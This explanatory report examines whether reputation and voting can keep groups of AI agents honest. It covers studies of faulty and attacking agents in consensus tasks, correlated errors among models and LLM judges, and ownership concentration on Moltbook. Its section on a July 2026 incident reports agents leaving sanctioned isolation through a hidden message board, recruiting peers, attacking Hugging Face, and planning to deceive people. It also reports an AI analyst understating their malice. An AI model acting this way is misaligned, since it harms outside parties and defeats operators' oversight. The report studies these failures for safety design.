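The researchers obtained confidence scores either by asking agents to state their confidence or by using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The table shows how often fully connected groups with six faulty agents chose the right answer. Each figure covers only ten questions, and the two columns use different models and question sets.

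| Task | Stated confidence | Internal probe |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% | 100% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 50% | 100% |
| Telling harmless requests from harmful ones (XSTest) | 30% | 100% |

The "malicious" agents tried to answer the questions and had no instructions to lie, but they ran on a weaker model than the honest agent, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4o mini. The researchers picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. Even so, in the mathematics test where agents stated their confidence, 70% of the first answers (49 of 70) were correct. The one honest agent gave at most 10 of the correct answers, so the six "malicious" agents were right at least 65% of the time.

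The probe faced a harder test because, on every question, only the honest agent started with the right answer. Its perfect record covers only ten questions and may not hold over more. On larger test sets, it judged about 85% of mathematics answers and 93–95% of safety answers correctly. The probe also needs access to each model's internal activity. An operator can arrange that for its own team, but in an open market the owner of a dishonest agent could submit a false score.

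Weak models that make honest mistakes often express some doubt, but an attacker that knows the rule will claim complete confidence, as the attacker in the SAC experiments did.

The type of task also matters, because an agent can redo a sum to check a neighbour's answer but has no equally definite way to check whether a question such as how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty is harmless. Stated confidence was also a poor signal on the safety task because the prompt asked how sure the agent was that it should answer. In an earlier pilot that used the same ten questions without confidence weights, a fully connected group got eight right instead of three.

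### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, groups often failed to agree even when every agent was honest. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposes a number, explains its choice to everyone and votes on whether to stop. A run ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds only if all the honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it.

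Ordinary software could get honest agents to agree on a number in one exchange, for example by having them all adopt the lowest number proposed. The LLM agents succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs without attackers.

| Runs without attackers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that attackers might be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that all agents were honest | 75.4% |
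| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Most failures were timeouts. Honest agents had instructions to look for the number most agents were proposing, but random starting numbers rarely produce a clear favourite.

The researchers then added one to four attackers to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Success became rarer, again mainly because the groups ran out of time. The attackers seldom got a group to settle on an invalid number. This was partly because the attackers were told that they would win if the deadline passed without agreement. Stopping also required votes from two-thirds of all agents, including attackers, so in a group of twelve with four attackers, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop at the same time.

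If a group stalls and can't finish a vote on isolating an agent, that agent stays in place. Agents also constantly hear through gossip that some of their peers may be dishonest, and in this game such a warning made honest agents slower to agree.

### Why the two studies disagree

A correct answer gives agents a reason to converge. Two agents that solve the same mathematics problem separately can both arrive at 35 without negotiating. In the number game, any agent's starting number is an acceptable answer, so agents that start with different numbers can agree only if some of them change theirs.

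The studies also define success differently. CP-WBFT uses a formula to pick the group's answer, so the group always finishes, even if its members disagree. When the seven agents were connected in a chain, the version with the probe picked the right answer every time, although only 43% of the agents held that answer at the end. The number game requires every honest agent to hold the same number and enough agents to vote to stop. If six of seven agents are faulty, the one honest agent meets the first requirement automatically.

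Deciding whether to isolate an agent can resemble either test, depending on whether the agents have something to check, such as a delivery log. If a trusted program collects the votes and counts them at a deadline, the group can avoid stalling, but it then depends on that program.

Both studies used small or old models. The large gap between the two Qwen models suggests that stronger models might agree more often, but the study included no larger ones.

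### How often different models make the same mistake

A group of honest agents can still reach the wrong verdict if its members tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on Stanford's Helm benchmarks, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

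Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. MiniRep's limit on clone groups would treat these two as separate models.

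Shared errors also affect the judges that reputation systems rely on. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A watchdog can likewise miss an agent's errors when it shares them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges picking the better of two responses. The table gives results on 400 pairs, including how many independent judges each group was effectively worth.

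| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier and 5 small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If three judges were each right 92% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The majority vote of the three most accurate judges here was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. Their errors were not independent even though the judges came from three different companies. The estimated correlation between their errors is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68, because the judges made few errors.

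Frontier and small open models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07). Adding the small models to the six frontier judges therefore doubled the effective number of independent judges, but the mixed group's majority was less accurate than that of the three best judges. On a second dataset, where judges chose the safer response, the mixed group's majority was the most accurate, at 71.3%. Designers may have to accept some less accurate judges in order to get independent ones.

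Estimates based on pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Only 17 problems were in this group, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Weighting votes by reputation cannot produce the right answer to such problems, because no model has proposed it.

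Reputation could help when some members know the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best single model scored 90.5%, so a system that had correctly identified it would have done better by following it than by counting votes.

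Different models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates carried as much information as 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1–0.3 as typical for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, so the gap between models and people may be smaller when both answer the same questions.

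Some of the measured overlap comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. The correlation could also be higher or lower for accusations against a peer than for exam questions and forecasts.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

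In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

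About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated through an unsanctioned message board. METR (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files, and reports that 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gave no number of participants, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

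The attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, but only 3.5% of all OpenAI's agents if it was running 20,000 in total. A gossip system draws its reports from the agents that communicate, and the attackers were a majority of those. The other agents can't all be counted as honest, either. Most never used the board, so their absence from the attack doesn't show that they would have refused to join.

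At least two agents objected to some of the activity. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong quote one agent that noticed the attack and decided, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." Another agent, which had already played an important part in the attack, vetoed a plan to deceive people. An agent that declines to join protects others only if it also warns someone who can act. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI was unaware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. If any agent tried to alert OpenAI's staff, the warning did not get through in time.

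The 700 agents did not act independently. OpenAI says that one internal research model primarily drove the incident. The agents also read each other's messages, and Axios describes a lead agent that assigned jobs to others. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates earlier unexpected communication between agents to May.

Redwood Research reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments for the group. This is a problem for any reputation system that relies on deterrence, because the threat of a low score deters only agents that put their own prospects first. However, readers of the report describe recruiters on the board approaching agents that had little to lose because they had almost used up their budgets or believed they had already failed.

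OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, not to police each other, so the incident did not test a reputation system. It does show that agents can use a communication channel for an attack as easily as for spreading warnings. If the agents on the board had rated each other, hundreds of participants could have given bad ratings to those that refused to help. MiniRep's limit would have reduced 700 equally weighted agents on one model to the weight of about five. But the limit would also have applied to any objectors running on that model, so the attackers would still have outvoted them within the group.

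The investigators had a similar problem with their own analysis. They had limited time and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had played a minor part in the incident. According to a passage that readers quote from the report, one of these analysts failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the action. METR found no evidence that either analyst misled it on purpose, but the second opinion made the assessment worse.

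### Who owns the agents on Moltbook

All the agents in the Hugging Face incident belonged to one company. Ownership is spread more widely on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, but Reid and colleagues cite figures of more than 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner. An average owner could therefore satisfy a rule requiring five confirmations many times over with their own agents.

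The average doesn't show how evenly the agents are divided among owners. If 170 people, or 1% of the owners, each ran 5,000 agents, they would control 850,000 of the 1.5 million. That would be enough to win any vote in which every agent counted equally, even if the other 99% of owners were honest.

Moltbook's ownership figures show that an honest majority of owners would not guarantee an honest majority of agents. The figures don't show how many agents were active or whether any owner used them to file false reports, and Moltbook was not a test of a reputation system either.

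Giving each owner one vote would fix that problem, but it would not make the votes independent. Suppose the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to 700 different customers. Counting by owner would have produced 700 separate witnesses, even though most of them might have been running the same model and reading the same messages.
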